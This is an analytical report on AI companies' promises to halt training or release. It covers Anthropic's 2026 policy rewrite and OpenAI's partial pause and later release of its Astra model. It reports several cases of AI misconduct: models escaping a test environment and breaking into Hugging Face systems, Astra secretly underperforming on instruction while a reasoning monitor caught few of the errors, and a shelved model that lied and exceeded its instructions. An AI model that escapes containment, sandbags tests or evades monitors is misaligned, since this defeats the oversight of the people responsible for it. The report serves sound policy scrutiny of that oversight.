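In late 2025, METR listed six Seoul signatories that had published no framework, including the Chinese companies 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu. Some may have published one since. For those that have not, the Seoul commitment is their only halt promise. On paper it is stronger than Amazon's, which covers only release. But it applies only above thresholds that each company sets for itself, so no one can show that a company without thresholds has crossed one.

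None of the twelve frameworks in METR's index comes from a Chinese company. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which make some of the strongest Chinese models, did not sign the Seoul commitments either. The nearest Chinese equivalent comes from AI45Lab, a research group whose *Publications* page lists a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* and a technical report that applies it. The framework covers thresholds, evaluation, mitigation and governance. Chinese companies could copy it, but it does not commit any of them to halting training or release.

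### Why METR and SaferAI give different pictures

METR counted nine frameworks with conditions for halting release and eight with conditions for halting development. These counts do not reflect how strong each condition is. They include Naver's rule on release and Nvidia's rule on development, although METR found no capability thresholds in either company's framework.

METR's survey can also be too strict. It does not credit Magic with a condition for halting release, although Magic requires safeguards before making a model widely available if tests show dangerous abilities. Later revisions to the frameworks have also changed the totals. Removing Naver's old rule lowers the number of conditions on release by one, and xAI's June 2026 edition adds one condition on development.

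Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI graded the quality of the twelve companies' policies on putting development on hold, and scored only four above 25 per cent. At least four of the eight companies that METR credits with a condition for halting development therefore scored 25 per cent or below, which is weak by SaferAI's standards.

Those standards are demanding. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argued in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, also from SaferAI, that AI companies often lack the systematic rigour of other high-risk industries. A low grade may therefore mean that a company falls short of good practice in those industries, not that its promise is worthless. Both organisations have some ties to developers. They helped G42 write its framework, and Amazon thanks METR for feedback on its own.

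### Do companies far from danger make the firmest promises?

A promise to halt has a low expected cost for a company that thinks it is unlikely to have to halt. Suppose a halt would cost either of two companies $1 billion. Company A estimates a 1 per cent chance of having to halt in the next two years, and company B estimates a 50 per cent chance. The promise then has an expected cost of $10 million for A and $500 million for B. This suggests that the companies furthest from their thresholds will make the least conditional promises.

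G42 and Magic fit this prediction. Neither makes the field's leading models, and their promises to pause training don't mention rivals. The leading developers' promises are weaker. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that company frameworks "have weak teeth", and that the fuller frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clarity about who decides.

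Other companies do not fit the idea that developers make strict promises when those promises would barely restrict them. Nvidia was not developing any frontier models, yet it promised hardly anything. Cohere, which is not among the leaders either, promised nothing. Naver dropped its rule without reporting that any of its models had come close to triggering it. Help with drafting does not explain the differences well either, since METR advised both G42 and Amazon, and only G42 promised to pause training.

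Companies are hard to compare because each sets its own thresholds. Microsoft rates a model high for autonomy if it can do several days' worth of general human work, or most coding tasks at an expert's level. Amazon's threshold requires full automation of AI research. The same model could be past Microsoft's threshold and far from Amazon's. A company may therefore be far from its threshold because its models are weak or because it set the threshold high, and a company that sets a high threshold is promising less. To test the prediction properly, someone would have to run the same tests on every company's best model, including unreleased ones, and compare the results on a common scale of danger.

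The history of individual companies gives it somewhat more support. Anthropic made its strictest promise in 2023 and narrowed its security standard just before it announced its first model with level 3 protection. In 2026, Meta replaced "stop development" with a requirement for safeguards, though it also lowered the trigger. Microsoft is a partial counterexample. It kept its pause rule when it revised its framework in February 2026, but it has not shown how close its models are to the high or critical level.

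Even if companies clearly weakened their promises as danger approached, there would be two possible explanations. A company may never have meant to keep its promise, or it may have learned, as its models improved, that its tests were unreliable or its thresholds badly drawn. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for relaxing its testing rules. The published texts don't show which motive mattered more, but they do show whether a company that removes a halt rule replaces it with an equally strict one. Naver removed its halt rule without doing so.

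## Anthropic's 2026 policy: holding back only if rivals are behind or also careful

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise that, regardless of what its rivals did, it would stop training and releasing models whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to delay only if it is clearly ahead of every rival, or if every rival at or near the same level is demonstrably careful. Both requirements apply only to models powerful enough to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. If some rivals are careful and one is not, Anthropic may choose to stop but has not promised to.

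### What version 3.0 removed and what replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer requires the company, by default, to withdraw a model and pause training when it cannot provide adequate safeguards. The company still uses the term AI Safety Level, but only for protections it already has in place. For future models, it describes the argument about risk that a developer should be able to make instead of listing required controls, an approach it found too rigid.

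The new policy centres on a table that lists, for each threshold, Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans whatever other companies do. It writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Anthropic's plans for less dangerous models are similar to its recommendations. If a model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known biological or chemical weapon, Anthropic promises to keep its level 3 protections or better, and expects them to satisfy its recommendations. The plans and recommendations differ much more for models that automate AI research. Anthropic recommends security around level 4 on the RAND scale, along with controls that would restrain even a company's chief executive. Its own plan is to pursue ambitious security research projects, log all critical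 development work and have AI check the logs, test its models' tendencies, and publish what it finds. Anthropic would still have kept its promise if the research didn't improve security.

Anthropic sets more detailed goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It describes these as public goals rather than hard commitments, and missing one would not halt training or release. One goal was to build a way of finding jailbreaks that matched the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic judged the result itself, but the example suggests that a public goal with a date can speed up work.

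The company also promises a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe the absolute risk remaining after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead.

Anthropic must follow a stricter procedure when it considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own models add little to that risk. The report must then compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its rivals', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. OpenAI's 2025 exception requires no such vote. The trust may be a weaker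 check than it appears. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October securities filing as showing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

### Why Anthropic gave up the unilateral promise

Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back but nobody gains much by holding back alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

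Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

This argument does not explain why Anthropic had to drop the standing duty, because its 2024 footnote already made an exception for careless rivals. Anthropic could have kept its promise to stop and used the footnote if the situation it feared arose.

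In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic argues that one company alone might be unable to put in place some of the safeguards needed at higher levels. It cites level 5 on RAND's security scale, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND calls that level "currently not possible" and thinks reaching it will probably take help from national security agencies. A duty to reach such a level before continuing could have stopped Anthropic indefinitely, even if every rival were careful. The footnote would not have helped because it applied only to careless rivals.

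In 2023 METR suggested that a developer might promise to pause indefinitely over abilities that no safeguard could yet contain, but Anthropic chose not to make that promise. It could have kept the old structure and defined the level 4 and level 5 safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would go against the spirit of the policy. This counts in its favour, since outsiders would have found a hollow promise to halt harder to criticise than an openly weaker one.

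Anthropic also found its thresholds less clear than it had hoped. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not prove that the risk is high. It supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had wanted to persuade other companies and governments to act when a model crossed a threshold. It now thinks that uncertain results make a weak case for action, particularly when the American government is prioritizing competitiveness.

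The old unilateral requirement worked, despite this kind of uncertainty, at the only higher level where Anthropic had to meet it. When Anthropic could not rule out that a model needed level 3 protections, it applied them, and it says the burden on the company was reasonable. It also says the old policy led it to develop better filters against weapons questions. The case for removing the requirement depends on a forecast about levels the company had not reached, and Anthropic says it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching them.

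### The three situations in Appendix A

Anthropic's remaining duties to delay are in an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". The appendix lists three situations, worded identically in version 3.0 and in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Situation | Evidence required | Duty | When the duty ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a highly capable model | Delay development and deployment until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | When Anthropic has the argument, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
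| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make such an argument | Delay until Anthropic's overall protection is at least as good as theirs | When Anthropic has matched them, or the evidence no longer covers every such competitor |
| A competitor has one better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is significantly better and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything | No stated end |

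When Anthropic is in the lead, its duty to hold back is demanding. It covers development as well as deployment, and the required argument follows the industry recommendations, which are stricter than Anthropic's own plans. But the duty is hard to trigger, because Anthropic needs clear evidence about what rivals will soon build, much of which they keep secret. It is also easy to end, because Anthropic can resume once it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.

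Suppose Anthropic is about to finish a highly capable model in January and has clear evidence that its nearest rival will not have one until October. Anthropic cannot yet argue that the risk is contained, so it must delay. By July the rival is three months away. If Anthropic does not consider three months a significant lead, it may resume, even though the model is just as dangerous and its safeguards are no better. If the nearest rival is *L* months behind and Anthropic regards a lead of *s* months or less as insignificant, the duty to delay lasts at most *L* − *s* months, which is six months in this example. Anthropic has not published a value for *s*.

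If all the rivals that have caught up can make a strong argument for safety, Anthropic must match their protection before it continues. The policy compares overall protection, so weaker security might be acceptable if Anthropic's monitoring were better. Anthropic makes the comparison itself and promises only its "best efforts" to find out what the others do. This standard is still higher than the minimum in OpenAI's exception, because Anthropic must match rivals that have already shown they can contain the risk, rather than just be more protective than a careless one.

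The case where a competitor has one better safeguard could apply to any model, including those already on sale. If a rival introduced a much better filter for weapons questions and Anthropic could copy it just as cheaply, Anthropic would have to try to do so. It could keep releasing models in the meantime, and it would have no duty to copy the filter if doing so would cost considerably more than it had cost the rival.

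### Only "highly capable" models count

Both duties to delay apply only to models that Anthropic calls highly capable, meaning those it has concluded cross its threshold for automated AI research. A model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon would not qualify for that reason alone. Even if Anthropic were far ahead of everyone else with such a model and had weak safeguards, Appendix A would not require a delay. Anthropic's promise to maintain level 3 protections would still apply, but the policy no longer specifies that training or release must stop if those protections fail.

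In February 2026, a model counted as highly capable if Anthropic determined that it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met in either of two cases. In the first, models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. In the second, Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, automation is a plausible cause of much of it, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

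Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so doubling the pace means achieving that in one year. Anthropic compares the new pace with both the pace it would have expected without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.

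Under version 3.4, AI tools that only keep progress from slowing also do not trigger the duties. Suppose progress without the tools would slow from ninefold a year to threefold, and the tools bring it back to ninefold. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, since two threefold gains make a ninefold gain, but the overall pace has not changed. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue rather than speed up, and it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI. The rule fits that aim, but an AI system that did so much of the research would also have many opportunities to sabotage it, and the policy would not require a delay in this case even if Anthropic led the field.

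Anthropic has a separate threshold for misaligned AI systems with extensive access to sensitive assets. It promises to report on the risk from these systems, but the policy's appendix does not require it to delay if the threshold is met.

### Some rivals careful, others not

Suppose Anthropic and two rivals, D and E, are all about to finish highly capable models. Only D can make a strong argument that its model is safe. Anthropic is not clearly in the lead, because both rivals are close behind. Because E has poor safeguards, not every relevant competitor is careful, so Anthropic does not have to match D before continuing. It might have to try to copy one of D's better safeguards, but it would not have to delay anything to do so. Therefore, no row of the appendix requires Anthropic to stop.

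This case is likely to be common, because one careless company is enough to create it. If each of three rivals had an 80 per cent chance of being careful, independently of the others, all three would be careful about 51 per cent of the time. With five rivals, that would fall to 33 per cent. Anthropic would also need strong evidence that every rival was careful, so the duty would sometimes not apply even when all of them were.

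Under Appendix A, Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it has evidence that its rivals are behind or careful. OpenAI's 2025 clause and Anthropic's own 2024 footnote instead required safeguards by default and allowed the company to relax them if it had evidence that a rival was careless. The table compares the two designs for a company that has a highly capable model and lacks adequate safeguards.

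| What the company knows about its rivals | Standing duty with a competitor exception | Anthropic's Appendix A |
|---|---|---|
| None is close | It must stop | It must stop |
| All those close are careful | It must stop | It must stop until it matches them |
| One is careful and one careless | It may relax its safeguards if it meets the exception's conditions | It has no duty to stop |
| All those close are careless | It may relax its safeguards if it meets the exception's conditions | It has no duty to stop |
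| It cannot tell | It must stop | It uses its best judgment |

The most important difference, shown in the last row, is what a company must do when it lacks evidence about its rivals. A standing duty still requires it to keep its safeguards, while a competitor-dependent duty can leave it free to continue. Companies know little about each other's unreleased models, and Anthropic itself expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

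The exceptions also carried conditions that Appendix A lacks. OpenAI must announce publicly that it is relaxing its safeguards, and Anthropic would have had to amend its policy. If a rival is careless in 2026, Anthropic does not have to announce that the appendix no longer applies. Readers might learn this from the next Risk Report if Anthropic used a marginal-risk argument there.

### The April addition and later revisions

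Version 3.0 did not mention pausing outside the situations in Appendix A. On 2 April, in version 3.1, Anthropic added that the appendix leaves it free to hold back from training or deploying a model in other circumstances, and that even in such cases it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Anthropic described the changes in that version as mostly clarifications.

Without the passage, readers might think Anthropic would pause only in the listed situations that require a delay. But the company was already free to pause in others, and it has promised only to consider doing so. An outsider could not show that it had failed to consider a pause strongly enough.

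Anthropic released three more versions of the policy by July. Version 3.2, on 29 April, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. This made the policy somewhat harder to evade, because someone other than the chief executive could now call for an outside review.

On 26 May, version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Under the February version, a model reached the threshold if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support cause far more damage than COVID-19. Now the model must be able to replace the scarce specialists such a project would otherwise have to recruit, which raises the threshold, but damage comparable to COVID-19 is enough, which lowers it. Anthropic measures the model's help against a fixed baseline, a world with only the best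 AI models of 2023.

Version 3.4, of 8 July, requires Anthropic to disclose each time it removes material from a public Risk Report. It also guarantees access to the complete report for at least 200 employees, rather than for all staff with regular clearance as before. Anthropic says it reduced access because the company has grown and some of the information is sensitive. With this change, fewer people inside the company could notice and report a questionable decision.

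Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December. It had revised the research threshold twice in less than five months, and each revision could also change when the duties to delay apply. The board must approve changes in consultation with the trust, but Anthropic may publish them on the day they take effect.

### Anthropic's finding that it has met the threshold

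By November, the definition of a highly capable model mattered in practice. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a securities filing of 10 November that it had met the research threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible because the filing concerns the pace of research rather than a single model.

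It is unclear whether the duties in Appendix A have begun to apply. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold, which the company has not concluded about Mythos 5.2. But the duty that applies when Anthropic is in the lead also covers a highly capable model that it "will imminently develop", and the duty to match careful rivals would apply once such a model existed. According to Zinner, the filing does not identify the future models or give a date for them. Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold and would report further. If a future model did qualify, Anthropic would have to delay only if its rivals were behind or were all careful.

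Outside evidence suggests that the decision was close well before November. Anthropic's August Risk Report had put the acceleration at less than twofold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the figures in the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

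The public cannot examine most of this evidence, although METR could. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern about research methods, but the redactions prevent readers from checking whether the trigger has been met. METR's opinion also has no formal effect on the trigger, because a model counts as highly capable only when Anthropic concludes that it is.

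### Criticism and defence of the rewrite

Mowshowitz's main objection in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is that Anthropic no longer has to pass a safety check before it releases a model: "You can just release things." This is largely accurate. The Responsible Scaling Officer still approves relevant deployment decisions, but the policy does not set a standard that a model must meet for approval. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a schedule that is not tied to releases. When it releases a significantly more capable model, it must publish an analysis of the risks, and for a much riskier model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to do so. A finding of high risk would not by itself stop the release or the internal use.

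Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic would try to match careful competitors but would not delay if it failed. That is how the rule on a single better safeguard works. For highly capable models, however, the policy requires Anthropic to delay until it has matched its relevant rivals if all of them are careful. The criticism is sounder in the many cases where Anthropic cannot establish that they all are.

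GovAI found that some of Anthropic's former commitments are now recommendations to the industry. Outsiders can therefore no longer accuse Anthropic of breaking those commitments, and Anthropic can only report that it has fallen short of the recommendations. The employee who led the rewrite argued on the forum LessWrong that pausing unilaterally was never the main aim. Even if that is right, Anthropic could have kept the duty to stop for safeguards it already knew how to supply, and made that duty depend on rivals only for the more difficult ones.

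Anthropic's defence is strongest on disclosure. A reader of the 2025 policy might have expected the company to stop if it could not reach a level of security that it privately thought unattainable. The 2026 policy says plainly that Anthropic might not stop, and requires it to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its models add little to what rivals have already made possible. This gives regulators and the public better information about the danger, but they would still have to persuade the company to stop.

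Anthropic may also be more cautious than its policy requires. In October, Mowshowitz took its securities filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), presented the company's latest measures as voluntary steps towards the legislation it wants. He calls stopping or pausing AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable", but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Unlike the duties in Appendix A, that assurance does not depend on what rivals do. But it appears in an essay, not in the policy, and would take effect only if the company itself changed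 its mind about whether AI can be built safely.

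## OpenAI's Astra model: what happened when a halt rule was reached

In August 2026, OpenAI found that its unreleased model Astra might have Critical ability in cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires it to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls for a Critical standard. OpenAI paused only part of its work on Astra and began releasing the model 27 days after announcing the finding. It does not appear to have published a Critical standard.

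### From the July incident to the September release

In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI stopped research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or reach the internet, then decided job by job which could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well) on its latest models intended for release. The pause covered some of Astra's training.

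On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It gave updates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August and in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What the framework required |
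|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | No halt, since OpenAI had not rated any model Critical |
| 7 August | Said Astra might be Critical, and paused only the work on it that fell short of new security rules | A halt to development, if Astra had reached the threshold |
| 18 August | Reported that some Astra training met the new rules and that its largest planned training run was still on hold | The same |
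| 28 August | Restarted the large run | A specified Critical standard, and adequate safeguards during development |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, during development and before release |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra | The same |

The two-week pause was the broadest stop in the sequence, but OpenAI attributes it to an accident, the Hugging Face incident, so it did not result from the halt rule. The large run that waited until 28 August was apparently for a future version of Astra, not the one OpenAI was about to sell. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

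OpenAI released Astra first to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

### What stopped and what went on

In its August pause, OpenAI stopped only the individual pieces of work that did not meet the new security rules, so that, in its words, "further development of this model happens safely and securely". Eleven days later, a significant number of jobs were still waiting, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment research into the new environments first.

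OpenAI's new rules required stronger isolation for any job that ran code written by a model, and cut riskier jobs off from the internet so that one break-in should not be enough to get out. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra that involved tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each step and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

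That 30-minute rule is firmer than the framework's halt rule because it has a time limit and doubt counts in favour of stopping. But it stops a single job, whereas the framework's rule applies to the model's development.

Taken literally, "halt further development" does not allow some of Astra's training to continue on the grounds that it meets new security rules. One possible defence is that the rule did not yet apply, because it covers only models that have reached the Critical threshold, and OpenAI did not conclude that Astra had done so until 1 September. By then its safeguards were in place, so on this reading the rule never required it to stop anything. The 2023 framework would have closed this gap, because a forecast was enough to trigger a halt. Under the 2025 text, a company can keep developing a model while it is unsure whether the model has reached the threshold, and OpenAI was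 unsure about Astra for 25 days.

OpenAI did not rely on that defence. It said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, "as required by the company's preparedness framework", in the words of Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). So it accepted that the framework already applied on 7 August, but treated a duty to halt as a duty to slow down.

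Another defence is that OpenAI had already specified the safeguards it needed. Its 7 August announcement listed isolated test environments, restricted network access, encryption of the model's weights and universal monitoring. If that list counts as a Critical standard, OpenAI wrote it within a day of its finding, and the halt ended before anyone outside the company knew about it. If the list was only a start, some Astra training went ahead without the standard that the framework required first.

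In another respect OpenAI was stricter than its halt rule, because it made jobs wait until they complied with the new safeguards, while the rule required a wait only until the safeguards were specified. Suppose a company has ten training jobs and needs a week to write its Critical standard. Under the halt rule alone, all ten stop for that week and may then restart, a loss of ten job-weeks. Under OpenAI's approach, the three jobs that already meet the new security rules never stop, while the other seven wait three weeks for changes, a loss of 21 job-weeks. The second approach loses more training time and may well be safer, but development of the model never halts.

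OpenAI's reading also has a practical argument in its favor. Astra became safer partly through more training, including training to refuse harmful requests and respect security restrictions. A complete halt would have stopped that training too, unless the framework exempted safety work, as the 2023 version did. OpenAI could restore that exemption and still stop all other training. In August it allowed more than the exemption would have, because it let secure jobs continue whether or not their purpose was to make the model safer.

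### The missing Critical standard

The nearest thing to a published standard is a passage in *Path to Astra* headed "Safeguards required for critical capabilities". OpenAI writes that its safeguards must robustly prevent malicious users from developing attacks on previously unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems. They must also quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own, both during development and after release.

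These are aims, with no test or pass mark to show whether OpenAI has achieved them. They also came late, 25 days after the first warning and four days after the large run restarted. OpenAI says it restarted the run after putting new safety and security requirements in place, so it had some internal standard by 28 August. The framework requires OpenAI to specify a standard but not to publish it, so outsiders cannot tell whether it specified one in time.

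Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, described the safeguards in much more detail. It summarises an internal report that the Safety Advisory Group used to make its recommendation and that the leadership used to decide the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI withheld the full report partly because it contains information that could help attackers. That justifies hiding how a filter works, but publishing a required refusal rate, or the number of outside testers who must fail to break the safeguards, would help attackers much less. The public can see which safeguards OpenAI accepted for one Critical model but still doesn't know which ones it would have rejected.

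### How strong the evidence was

OpenAI was fairly cautious in rating Astra Critical. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general instruction. OpenAI had Astra attack a browser and an operating system under the supervision of its own experts, who were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. On the operating system, it started from an ordinary user's account and took control within 12 hours.

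Two targets may not count as "many", and an outside test was less conclusive. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have used those results to rate the model High, in which case the halt rule would not have applied, but it chose the stricter rating.

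The evidence on safeguards is more mixed. In tests of the model alone, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of cyber requests designed to trick it, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside companies found no trick that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious bypass. OpenAI's own searches found some tricks that produced help with attacks, and the company added protections against them.

OpenAI also restricted who could use Astra's cyber skills. Ordinary users got Astra to write a demonstration attack in 2.4 per cent of test tasks, while users approved under the Daybreak Blue programme succeeded in 92 per cent. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also prevent some legitimate defensive work.

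Monitoring became less reliable while OpenAI was relying on it more. Astra writes out its reasoning before it acts, and monitors read that reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, admitted that Astra has more control over this written reasoning than its predecessor did. Gonzales (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, called this an uncomfortable trade-off for a model that OpenAI describes as better aligned.

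In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught less than 11 per cent of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to underperform in secret, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Developers use tests to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, so a model that could hide its ability could score below the threshold and never trigger a halt.

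Astra did this only when instructed, and OpenAI's other tests suggest that it breaks rules less often than its predecessor. In a separate experiment with planted targets, monitors that could see both its actions and its reasoning caught every attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute had little time for its work and did not test whether Astra could do so. OpenAI went ahead partly because it regards alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional one.

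### No appeal to rivals

OpenAI did not invoke its 2025 clause on rivals' releases. It would have had to acknowledge publicly that it was using the clause, and it did not do so in any of its three announcements before the release. It also did not cite a rival's model as a reason to continue, either in those announcements or in the system card's account of the safeguards.

OpenAI came closest to mentioning competitors in a briefing on 18 August. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of an urgent need to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". He was explaining why the company was tightening its rules, not asking for an exception to them.

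This is weak evidence against the critics who expected the clause to drive OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI had little need for the exception because it could keep training under its own reading of the halt rule and then judge for itself that the safeguards were sufficient. The framework also allows OpenAI to consider rivals' models in that judgment without announcing it, and it may have done so.

### How OpenAI and others read the pause

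Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the pause as keeping an old promise to act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* contrasted this with Anthropic, which had said days earlier that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios also noted that both companies were preparing to go public and that "neither is stopping".

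Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the pause. She thought the length of a delay matters less than whether a company gives itself enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and would have lost more researchers without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already left. Freedman added that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally.

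Toner's test suits this case better than counting days, because a two-month halt with no new safeguards would have achieved less than OpenAI did in four weeks. But someone has to decide what counts as a reasonable standard, and OpenAI set the standard, did the work and judged the result.

Axios reported in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that by 10 August, three days after the first announcement, OpenAI was saying it would eventually release Astra. Axios thought the slowdown might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks. That makes it a real precedent, but for a delay that the company had already said would end in release.

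### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

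OpenAI's stated reason for scrapping Astra 6.1 was the model's behavior rather than its capabilities. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had scored poorly on alignment tests. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond its instructions when pursuing a task.

This was a firmer stop than the one in August because OpenAI gave up a product it had been about to sell, but it is harder to connect to a particular promise. The framework's thresholds describe abilities, so a model does not cross one by lying more often. The decision does fit the rule that a dangerous model needs safeguards against its own harmful actions before release, since a Critical model that ignores its instructions is more dangerous than one that follows them. But OpenAI referred to a "bar" that is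 not public, so outsiders cannot tell how far short the model fell or whether a slightly better one would pass.

Jackson gave OpenAI a fair amount of credit for the decision, and for recent pauses in development over similar concerns, but objected that a private company should not be making such decisions. The objection would hold even if OpenAI always decided well. In September the company released one model and withheld another. Both choices may have been right, but the public had to accept OpenAI's account of what separated a model it could release from one it could not.

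### The unfinished rewrite

In May 2026, OpenAI still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. On 18 August it wrote that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current text. It promised to revise the framework to cover safeguards throughout training and deployment and to better reflect the abilities of future models.

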